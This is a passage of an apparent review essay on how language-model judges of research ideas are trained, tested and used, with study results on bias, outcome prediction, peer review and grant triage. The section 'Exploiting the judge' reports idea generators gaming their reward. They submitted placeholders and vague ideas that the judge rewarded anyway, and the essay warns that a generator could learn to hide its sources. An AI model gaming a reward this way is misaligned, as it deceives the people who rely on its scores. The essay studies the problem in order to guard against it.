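A trained judge learns its raters' preferences whether or not they are sensible. Gu and colleagues trained models on individual raters' scores. The model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted Haiku's preferences 92% of the time, but one PhD researcher's only 46% of the time.

What a judge has already learned may matter more than a little personal feedback. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, started with a judge of general scientific taste and adapted it to each of seven quantum researchers using 15 of that person's comparisons. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the adapted judge scored 0.69 on new comparisons, up from 0.68 before the adaptation. With the same feedback, the score was 0.64 when they started from SciJudge and 0.58 when they started from a general-purpose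 judge. The test had only 70 comparisons.

Authors surveyed by Bao and colleagues preferred probable hypotheses and ones like their own. A judge trained on their willingness to pursue a hypothesis would learn both preferences. A hypothesis would need about two and a half extra points of novelty to offset the loss of one point of probability, based on the weights Bao and colleagues estimated.

Their reward model avoids some of this by scoring each criterion separately, so the user decides how much each one counts. That choice matters because the criteria conflict. In medicine, a version trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis just 41% of the time. But separate scores can't remove a preference already present in the ratings, such as authors' tendency to find hypotheses like their own more probable. The model has probably learned this tendency, but Bao and colleagues infer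 this from the ratings and have not measured it in the model's scores.

### Going out of date

The evidence on whether a trained judge goes out of date is more direct. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and another on recent ones. On the 2025 test articles, the older model was right 47% of the time and the newer one 58%. The older model put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards as competition for journal space increased. The older model also had a quarter fewer training examples, which may explain some of the gap. It still did better than the experts' majority vote.

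SciJudge showed no decline on papers from 2025, but its training data ran through 2024, so this tests it over only about a year. Bao and colleagues raise the deeper problem that researchers keep revising what counts as a good idea. They argue that a model can learn current taste, but that it is harder to teach it the practice by which taste changes. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding. Still, retraining a model on recent verdicts would at least require people to keep making them.

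### Exploiting the judge

Developers also use judges to train idea generators, rewarding the generator when the judge scores its ideas highly. This also rewards the generator for ideas that the judge overrates by mistake. An error that rarely matters when the judge scores ordinary proposals can become common once the generator has learned to produce ideas that trigger it.

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) trained an idea generator with a prompted judge, which rewarded an idea if it matched the abstract of a real paper on the same question. The generator learned to write very long or vague ideas, and placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which had the real abstract in its prompt, filled in the missing idea itself and rewarded it as a match.

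The team tried more than 50 prompts for the judge and eventually had several models debate each verdict. On 177 cases labelled by seven experts, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward rose from 85% with a single call to 100% with the debate. This is encouraging, but they chose the design using the same 177 cases, and a newly trained generator could find flaws that those cases don't contain.

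A judge may also reward dishonesty. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports a pilot in which a judge treated citations of earlier work as a sign that an idea was unoriginal, and giving the judge retrieval did not solve the problem. A generator trained against such a judge could learn to hide its sources, though the pilot did not train one.

It is less clear how badly generators exploit judges trained on human preferences, because many studies check the results with other language models. Tong and colleagues trained a generator called SciThinker to write follow-up ideas that win comparisons judged by a small version of SciJudge. In 81.5% of comparisons, a majority of three other language models preferred its ideas to the untrained generator's. The figure was still 73% when an untrained model supplied the rewards instead of SciJudge, so most of the improvement didn't depend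 on learning from citations. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also trained a generator against a citation-based reward and reports better ideas according to three language models. If these evaluators reward the same superficial features as the judge, they will count exploitation as improvement.

Before Gu and colleagues' reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the score. A separate judge subtracts points for faults such as unsupported claims and repackaged earlier work, and ideas also lose points for excessive length. The two PhD researchers each compared 30 pairs of ideas, with one idea in each pair from the generator trained on their own ratings and the other from GPT-4.1. They preferred their own generator's idea in 19 and 17 pairs respectively. Matching GPT-4.1 would be a respectable result for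 generators so much smaller, but random choices would favour the generators at least this often 10% and 29% of the time. Thirty pairs each are therefore too few to show that the researchers really liked the ideas their reward models had scored highly.

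## Checking judgements against what happened when ideas were carried out

Agreement with experts shows only that a judge reaches similar judgements, and the experts may be wrong. Researchers can test both the judge and the experts by recording their judgements, carrying out the ideas and comparing the judgements with the results. The comparison is fair only if high-scoring ideas get no extra effort and the people who assess the results don't know the earlier scores.

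Researchers have used four kinds of outcome, and each leaves something out.

| Outcome | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental result | Whether a method worked, or beat another method, on particular tests | Whether the question mattered, and whether poor execution spoiled a good idea |
| Reviewers' scores for the finished work | Experts' opinion of the idea together with its results | Still an opinion, on which experts often disagree |
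| Citations | How much other researchers used or mentioned the work | Slow to arrive, and partly due to fame, resources and a popular topic |
| Later publications | Whether other people pursued the same idea | Whether the idea was any good, and ideas that nobody else had |

These outcomes can conflict. Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted NeurIPS papers. Even whether an experiment counts as a success depends on the pass mark chosen. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI models propose small experiments and set a pass mark for each in advance. Four of the proposals tested the same hypothesis, and the three language models that reviewed the results rated all four as supporting it. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

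### Carrying out ideas from people and from a model

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from the original rating study, whose reviewers had found a model's ideas more novel than human ones. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, so nobody could pick the most promising idea. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers didn't know which were which.

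They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent an average of 103 hours on this work. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project got four or five reviews. The table compares the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the ideas were carried out.

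| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The second group of reviewers may have been stricter, since there is more to criticise in a finished paper. That would lower the scores of human ideas too, and may be why their overall score fell by 0.63 points. But the scores of the model's ideas fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than those of human ideas, a statistically significant difference on all four criteria. Human ideas ended up ahead on every criterion, but this reversal is less certain because none of the final gaps is significant when each idea counts once.

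Poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop. Researchers who were given the model's ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on them, but reviewers gave both groups nearly identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Six of the model's ideas called for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages. The researchers used automatic evaluations instead to save time and money, but leaving out those six ideas doesn't change the conclusions.

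The written reviews suggest a better explanation. The first reviewers often assumed the method would work and judged how good the paper would be if it did. The second group could see whether it worked, and also noticed missing comparisons, weak metrics and heavy computing requirements.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because failure doesn't make a method less new. Perhaps the second group found earlier work that the first had missed, as happened with the resonance proposal. Or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of the rest of the paper.

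### What the first ratings were worth

The first ratings also poorly predicted which individual projects would turn out well. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the project was carried out was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for human ones. Effectiveness scores are the most direct test, because the first reviewers had to predict something the second group could look up. Their correlations were 0.17 for the model's ideas and 0.02 for human ones.

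Some of this weakness is due to noise in both sets of scores. If two panels judge the same underlying quality, the correlation between their average scores is limited to

√(reliability of the first average × reliability of the second average)

Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.25, which is within the range Hesselberg and colleagues found for grant applications. An average of two reviews has a reliability of 0.40, and an average of four has 0.57. The highest correlation to expect between these two averages is √(0.40 × 0.57), or about 0.48.

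The observed correlations are well below that. Combining the figures for human and machine ideas gives a correlation of about 0.02 for the overall score, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.30 to 0.33. The first ratings could still contain some information about the final scores, but noise alone probably doesn't explain why they predicted those scores so poorly. An automated judge that reproduced the first ratings perfectly would have favoured the model's ideas for the same mistaken reasons.

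All the ideas were about prompting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may well produce ideas that hold up better when carried out. It is less clear that experts have become better at judging ideas without seeing results.

### Predicting which idea will win

A model trained on past results might predict new ones better than experts do. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods, such as two ways to jailbreak a chatbot, that conference papers had compared on at least three benchmarks. The judge reads descriptions of the two methods without their results and predicts which one won on more benchmarks.

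GPT-4.1 was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs after it was trained on 6,000 pairs and given a system that searches for and summarises related papers. Before training, it was right on just over 51%, even with the search system.

As in the SciJudge tests, an answer counted only if it was right in both orders, so a model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, not 50%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but a model with some ability and a strong bias towards one position could also score about 51%.

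For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs on topics they knew. Five researchers judged each pair, spending an average of nine minutes per prediction.

| Who predicted the 45 results | Correct |
|---|---|
| Trained system | 64.4% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 60.0% |
| Majority vote of five researchers | 48.9% |

The system got 29 pairs right and the majority vote got 22. With so few pairs, a lead of seven could be luck. The best researchers' 60% is also too high, because Wen and colleagues picked those researchers using their scores on the same pairs.

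The researchers agreed with the majority vote 75% of the time, but each person's vote is part of that majority. Five people guessing at random would agree with their own majority 69% of the time on average. The researchers therefore shared few opinions about which method would win, and the opinions they did share did not help them predict the winner.

### Checking for leaked answers

A model could appear to predict results that it had already read. Wen and colleagues took several precautions:

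- Every test pair included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.
- The search system could use only papers from before that date.
- Annotators checked the test pairs against the original papers and corrected or removed faulty ones.

They also tested whether the system relied on superficial cues. It slightly favoured longer descriptions but did not depend much on which method was newer. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing method made little difference.

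The strongest check used unpublished work from the study that Si and colleagues later reported. Wen and colleagues paired each new idea with the baseline it was meant to beat, which gave 33 pairs after they removed ties. The system judged 21 correctly, or 63.6%. Because the work was unpublished, the system could not have read the results beforehand, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas lost to their baselines, a judge could also score well by always choosing the baseline.

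Predicting a benchmark result is narrower than judging an idea's worth. Both methods in a pair pursue the same goal, so the judge never has to decide which problem matters more. A tiny, expensive improvement can count as a win. Novelty doesn't count, so a disguised copy of a good method, such as the resonance proposal, could beat an original rival. Wen and colleagues also left out papers that aimed to understand or rethink something rather than improve a score.

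### Newer predictors

Smaller models can learn this task too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on results from public leaderboards. It got 77.1% of new pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Another version got 67.5% of test pairs from Wen and colleagues right, though it was not trained on their data.

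The advantage largely disappeared outside language processing. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular prediction, the model that had scored 77.1% got 46% right, the same as GPT-5, and the best trained version got 49%. Mule and colleagues also count a pair as wrong if the model's answer changes when the order is reversed, so these scores are above the 25% expected from guessing independently each time. But the training seems to have taught the models more about language research than about judging methods in general.

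Untrained models have improved since Wen and colleagues' study. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of planned changes to AI systems, such as a different optimiser or mix of training data, and compared its predictions with real experiments in several settings. Without records of earlier experiments, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual results. With records from the same setting, this rose to 0.77. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, these correlations correspond to ordering about 68% and 79% of random pairs correctly.

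The records mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models did better with records than the strongest did without them. This suggests that a judge of research ideas would benefit from a laboratory's own past results, including its failures. However, choosing among changes to one system is closer to tuning than to choosing a research question.

Kanke tested models on the models' own experiments. Six models each read seven recent language-processing papers, working alone and as a team, and usually proposed five experiments each time. They estimated the probability that each experiment would pass and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate AI agent then attempted all 415 experiments.

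The forecasts were more accurate than one based only on how often other experiments had passed, with an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.192 against 0.240. The rankings were less useful. A model's top-ranked experiment was also the one that automated auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing whichever experiment the model had written down first worked about as well.

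A model can therefore be fairly good at predicting whether an experiment will pass without being good at choosing which one to run. Experiments that fail can also be useful. The reviewers judged that half of the technically sound experiments that failed still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. All these assessments of value came from language models, and Kanke did not compare them with human judgements.

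### Citations

Citations provide an outcome for published papers without anyone repeating the work. *TastyBench* used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. It selected 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement-learning methods for improving language models' reasoning. Models read a paragraph describing each paper's main idea, without the results, and compared the papers in pairs.

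Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the citation ranking poorly, even when asked directly which paper had gained citations faster. When Gemini could read the full introductions and methods, its ranking correlated at 0.53 with the real one. *TastyBench* considers predicting this ranking well a rough minimum for superhuman taste and concludes that the models don't have it.

The conclusion may be right, but the benchmark doesn't establish it. Introductions often discuss a paper's results, so it may be impossible to reach 0.53 from the idea alone. Nobody tested people on the task. The papers were also hard to tell apart, since all were on similar topics and already had at least 20 citations. Tong and colleagues got much better predictions using pairs with a clear difference in citations.

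Citation velocity may also reflect the authors' prestige or their access to computing power, as *TastyBench* acknowledges. A judge could predict it well by recognising the kind of work that rich laboratories do. Tong and colleagues matched papers by field and year, which removes some unfair comparisons but does not control for prestige or computing power.

Checking judgements against citations takes years. In *MIRAI* (2026), a model predicted which papers published between April 2025 and April 2026 would have the greatest impact over five years. The earliest of those predictions can't be checked until 2030.

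A faster method is to look at citations of similar papers. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) used this to estimate that machine-written ideas would have 21% less impact than human papers that built on the same earlier work. But in a test on human papers, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' own citation scores. That may be enough to compare large groups, but it is little help in choosing a single idea.

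### What other researchers went on to publish

Another approach is to give a model only older literature and see whether its ideas resemble later papers. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had a Llama model write 200 ideas, half of them with retrieval, using literature from before June 2023. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea's score depended on the citations and publication venue of its best match, and an idea without a match got zero.

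Of the ideas generated with retrieval, 81% matched a later paper, compared with 42% of those generated without it. An automated judge gave the two groups almost the same overall scores. Jiang concludes that the judge missed a real difference in quality.

This test has two problems. The Llama model's training data ran until December 2023, so it could have seen some of the "future" papers. The size of the gap also depends heavily on how similar two texts must be to count as a match. With a loose threshold, the ideas written with retrieval scored only 1.1 times as high as the others, but with a strict one they scored 3.8 times as high.

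The scoring formula gives 0.4 points for a paper at a leading conference and up to 0.6 for citations. The median score of the ideas written with retrieval was 0.403, which corresponds to a leading-conference paper with hardly any citation credit. For a typical idea, the score therefore measures little more than whether the idea resembled a paper at a leading conference.

*IdeaTaste*, published in November 2026, applies this method to four research communities. It uses more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote from the literature up to 2025. A language model summarised each proposal and each 2026 paper under five headings, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. Another model then checked which headings matched.

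Rare matches count for more. If a share p of human papers match another human paper on a heading, that heading's weight is −log₂ p. In code generation, one of the four areas, 25% of papers shared a problem with another paper and 3.6% shared a research plan, so a match on the problem has a weight of 2.0 and a match on the plan has a weight of 4.8.

On average, the proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as the papers matched each other. They did somewhat better in choosing what to cite, at 26%. The proposals matched the communities' problems more often than their solutions. For example, one paper's method trains part of a model to reuse recently loaded components, which reduces slow transfers from memory. One proposal addressed the same delay by instead predicting which components the model would need and loading them early.

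Writing more proposals didn't close the gap. The 2026 authors had an advantage because they could respond to events that the proposals' writers couldn't see in the 2025 literature. But newer training data didn't seem to help, since the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four later ones.

### Whether these measures reward conformity

Citations and later publications both depend on what other researchers choose to work on. An idea can score well because many people were about to have it anyway, in which case proposing it adds little. Even a good idea gets no credit for matching later publications if nobody else thinks of it.

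This makes one of Jiang's main findings hard to interpret. Among the ideas written with retrieval, those that the automated judge considered more novel tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang argues that the judge was impressed by ideas that only sounded novel. But ideas that really are more novel should also match fewer later papers, a conformity bias that Jiang acknowledges, so the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

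Vague ideas may have an advantage too. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5 models scored better than GPT-4.1 at forecasting later work, but also made broader forecasts. The researchers couldn't determine how much of the advantage came from breadth.

*IdeaTaste* uses the level at which human papers match each other as the baseline for proposals, because most human papers are also unlike the rest. This comparison still doesn't show whether a group of proposals is more original than the human papers or worse. To address this, 11 experienced reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 human papers without being told which were which. Half of the proposals had a matching human paper and half did not.

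The table shows the average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Overall | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 49 | 75 | 71 |
| Proposals with a match | 39 | 66 | 54 |
| Proposals without a match | 38 | 61 | 47 |

*IdeaTaste* concludes that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities, but the evidence is mixed. Reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to succeed less often, yet gave them almost the same overall scores as the matched ones. In the study by Si and colleagues, such forecasts of success had almost no correlation with results. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as machine-written, so they could often tell the source.

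The models' individual results are a stronger reason not to equate matching later papers with quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the highest rating, 46.9, although it matched among the fewest.

### Ideas that nobody pursues

Most rejected ideas never have an outcome. If a funder turns down an excellent proposal and nobody else takes it up, no later result will reveal the mistake. Jaffe and Sherburn point out in *TasteVal* that most tests of research judgement look back at completed work. Published work also leaves out many failures, so a judge that does well on it may still be poor at recognising ideas that won't work.

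A good judge can also look bad when only the ideas it scored highly are carried out. Suppose that a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with results across all ideas, and that both follow bell curves. If a funder selects only the fifth of ideas with the highest scores, the correlation among those ideas will be about 0.26, because their scores differ less than the scores of the full set.

One solution is to carry out some low-scoring ideas as well. A funder could support every idea in the top fifth and a random tenth of the rest, then count each randomly chosen idea ten times when analysing the results. This estimates how well the judge would have done if the funder had supported every idea. Researchers have to put as much effort into the randomly chosen ideas as into the top fifth, or the comparison will overstate the judge's accuracy.

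The time and money needed to carry out ideas depend on the research. The 43 projects that Si and colleagues studied took about 4,400 hours of work. In Kanke's study, a single model's five experiments cost about $15 on average, including the cost of proposing them, because AI agents did the work and each had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor. At that price, researchers can afford to test even the ideas a judge ranks last. Few ideas outside computing can be tested so quickly.

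## Dividing the work between experts and automated judges

Whether an automated judge suits a task depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone would notice it, not just on whether the judge does better than experts. A researcher can check and discard a bad suggestion in minutes, but nobody may ever find out that a judge has rejected a good idea.

### Finding related work

Searching for earlier work is the easiest task to hand over to an automated judge, because a person can check each result by opening the paper. A false lead wastes a little reading time, but a missed paper can waste far more time. A group that pursued the resonance proposal could have spent about 100 hours, the average for the projects that Si and colleagues studied, on a method somebody had already published.

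People aren't reliable at this task either, as the reviewers of the resonance proposal showed. OpenNovelty, by contrast, caught nearly all the paraphrased papers in Liu and Zhai's collections, though those collections were fairly small.

Judging novelty from the search results is harder, and retrieval didn't reliably improve the verdicts in tests by Sternlicht and colleagues. It makes more sense for the system to list the closest papers and the parts that overlap, and for an expert to decide whether the remaining differences matter. An empty list is weak evidence of novelty, because the search may have missed relevant papers.

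### Checking soundness

For *SoundnessBench*, Ho and colleagues removed the results from papers submitted to the ICLR conference and asked 12 models whether the remaining plans were sound. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones.

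The gap between the two approval rates was 18 points with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

Some models did much better than the average. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 approved 75% of the sound proposals and 35% of the unsound ones, but with the strict prompt it rejected all 1,099 proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with the strict prompt as GPT-5.4 did with the ordinary one, but only with the strict prompt. Newer models may do better, but anyone using one would need to test the prompt with that model.

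The labels came from reviewers who had read complete papers, so some flaws may not have been visible in the plans. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers called unsound. The published percentages imply that the researchers and the conference reviewers agreed on about 260 of the 327, or 80%. People can therefore often reach the reviewers' verdict without seeing results, although the benchmark made this easier by excluding proposals with middling scores.

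ScholarEval, an automated evaluator that retrieves related papers, still approved 66% of the unsound proposals at the highest pass mark that Ho and colleagues report.

Models are better at catching gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A research group could reasonably use a model to catch such mismatches and to list possible flaws for an expert to check, but it shouldn't rely on the model's approval. A group that follows a wrongly approved plan loses what it spent on the experiments but will probably find out why the plan failed, whereas it probably won't find out what it lost by dropping a plan the model wrongly rejected.

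### Improving a design

Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first. At least two experts attempted each task, and people and models each had up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

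The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing of the best expert attempts. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

These tasks suit automation because each one provides a fast and reliable score. A poor experiment wastes some computing time, and the model can correct its mistake in the next one. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, most research doesn't provide a fast and reliable score, so the result on all eight tasks probably overstates how well models would do elsewhere.

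Models were also worse at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between runs and ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The results therefore don't show that people were more inventive than the models on these tasks.

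Models have also improved at designing studies in political science, where designs can't be scored quickly. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes SnyderBench, in which 19 models proposed studies of cause and effect in American politics. Human and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. The human graders were PhD candidates who didn't know Snyder's work well. For each pair, they judged which design would more convincingly answer its own question and which proposal would teach us more about something important.

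GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the models released since January 2026 have won more often than they have lost, largely because they learned to look for natural experiments, in which an outside event assigns people or places to different conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its design comparisons, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese news report on the benchmark (杨, 2026).

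Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists now expect stronger evidence of cause and effect, so the 93% result doesn't show that the model designs better studies than Snyder would today. The graders also judged the designs on paper, where a natural experiment can look convincing even if the data turn out to be unusable.

The harm from a bad design depends mainly on how soon researchers would discover the problem. A group can let a model choose its next computer experiment with little supervision, but an expert should check the design of a clinical trial or a survey that the group can run only once.

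### Giving feedback

The best case for automation comes from reviews of finished papers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 papers and 134 expert reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. The reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality.

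Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the experts and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews, both overall and in up to seven areas such as methods, framing and use of sources. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review counted as better only if it won both times. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the area and the judge. The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources.

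King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether a language model simply favors another model's writing, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still chose the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it could also read the manuscript.

Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing that a model had written one in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. This is the best evidence that the result isn't just one model favouring another, but it covers only ten papers.

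Erz (2026) collects several objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. The papers were mostly quantitative, a language model came up with the areas of comparison, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The last is probably the most serious, because an editor from another field can tell whether a review is thorough and constructive but can't easily tell whether its advice is right.

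Specialists did judge the reviews in an earlier study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating whether 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, significant and supported by evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining all three, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer.

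The AI reviewers made incorrect criticisms more often than the top-rated people did, the opposite of what King and Worthington found. The models were older, and specialists may also catch mistakes that other judges miss. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

Two AI reviewers also raised the same issue more often than two people did (21% of the time versus 3%). An author who wants a range of objections would therefore gain less from adding a second AI reviewer than from adding a second person.

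The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside at least two human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest lead was 0.67 points, for finding technical errors. They rated the AI reviews lower than the human ones for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from AI, so their opinions of AI may have influenced their ratings.

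Committee members' answers suggest that the two kinds of review complement each other. About 47% said the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI review judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

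Biswas and colleagues found a similar weakness when they planted 783 errors in published papers. Their system caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of the errors about a paper's significance. A single prompt did worse on both, so checking in several stages helped.

These results don't show that models can choose research ideas. A judge of ideas has to predict results that a reviewer of a finished paper can see. The rapidPeer reviewers were also told not to focus on whether a paper met a particular journal's standard, so the study tested advice rather than selection. A review with ten suggestions can be valuable even if three are wrong, because the author can ignore those three. But if a judge picks the wrong idea out of ten, better ones may be dropped.

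Bad feedback mostly just wastes an author's time if the author can recognise it. A new PhD student may not recognise it, and could spend weeks on an unnecessary analysis. King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers, which would be the most direct test of the advice.

### Shortlisting

Suppose that a funder receives 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are good, and uses an automated judge to decide which ones experts will read. The judge passes 60% of the good ideas and 30% of the rest:

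good ideas passed = 0.6 × 50 = 30

other ideas passed = 0.3 × 950 = 285

The experts read 315 ideas, of which 30 are good. A random 315 would contain about 16 good ones. At 32 minutes per idea, the average in Si and colleagues' rating study, the judge saves the experts about 365 hours of reading, but they never see 20 of the good ideas.

The table compares this judge with three others. Their pass rates are for sound and unsound proposals in *SoundnessBench*, so the figures only illustrate the trade-off.

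| Judge | Ideas experts read | Good ones among them | Good ones in a random pick of that size | Good ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 315 | 30 | 16 | 20 |
| Average of 12 models, ordinary prompt | 749 | 46 | 37 | 4 |
| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 207 | 18 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 374 | 37 | 19 | 13 |

The lenient judge rejects few good ideas but reduces the experts' reading by only a quarter, while the strict one eliminates most of the reading but rejects nearly two-thirds of the good ideas.

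The funder can't see these losses by looking at the shortlist, which in the invented example has almost twice as many good ideas as a random selection. To estimate them, the funder can take a random 100 of the 685 rejected ideas and mix them, unlabeled, into the experts' pile. On average, about three of the 100 will be good. Each audited idea represents 6.85 rejected ones, so finding three good ones suggests that the judge rejected about 21 good ideas in total.

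A single audit of this size gives only a rough estimate. If the experts find three good ideas, the 95% confidence interval for the total lost runs from roughly 6 to 55. The sample also has about a 4% chance of containing no good ideas. Pooling the results of several funding rounds would give a better estimate.

Experts' mistakes can also distort the audit. Suppose they recognise 80% of good ideas but also approve 10% of the others. They would approve about 12 out of 100 rejected ideas, but only two of those would be good. If the funder took these approvals at face value, it would estimate that the judge had rejected 82 good ideas, when there were only 50 to begin with. A second group of experts could read those 12 independently. If they were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, they would approve about three, bringing the estimate back to around 20.

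The audit adds about 53 hours of reading, but it finds some good ideas that would otherwise be missed. If the experts judged perfectly, they would find about 33 good ideas by reading the shortlist and the audit sample, compared with 21 by reading 415 ideas chosen at random.

The loss is worse if several funders use the same judge. Suppose applicants send their ideas to two funders whose judges have the same pass rates but make unrelated mistakes. Both judges would reject 16% of the good ideas (0.4 × 0.4), or 8 of the 50. If the funders instead used one judge that gave the same verdicts each time, both would reject the same 20. The overlap that Kim and colleagues found between AI reviewers suggests that even different models would share many mistakes.

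This kind of shortlisting has already caused a dispute in Britain. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had eliminated half of the applications to a cybersecurity funding call before any person saw them. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, funded the call. After a backlash, CRANE, the body handling the applications, said it would look at all of them again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). A full reassessment can correct individual mistakes, but it gives up the time the AI saved. An audit before the decisions went out would have shown, with much less work, whether the system was rejecting good applications.

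### Choosing which question matters

The models that did well on study design in SnyderBench mostly lost on the value of their questions. 杨 reports that only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder's papers on this measure, and that no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra, which won 93% on design, did worse on questions than some less capable models.

The results of *IdeaTaste* don't contradict this, because they measure whether models pick the problems that other researchers go on to study, and graders might not consider those problems important.

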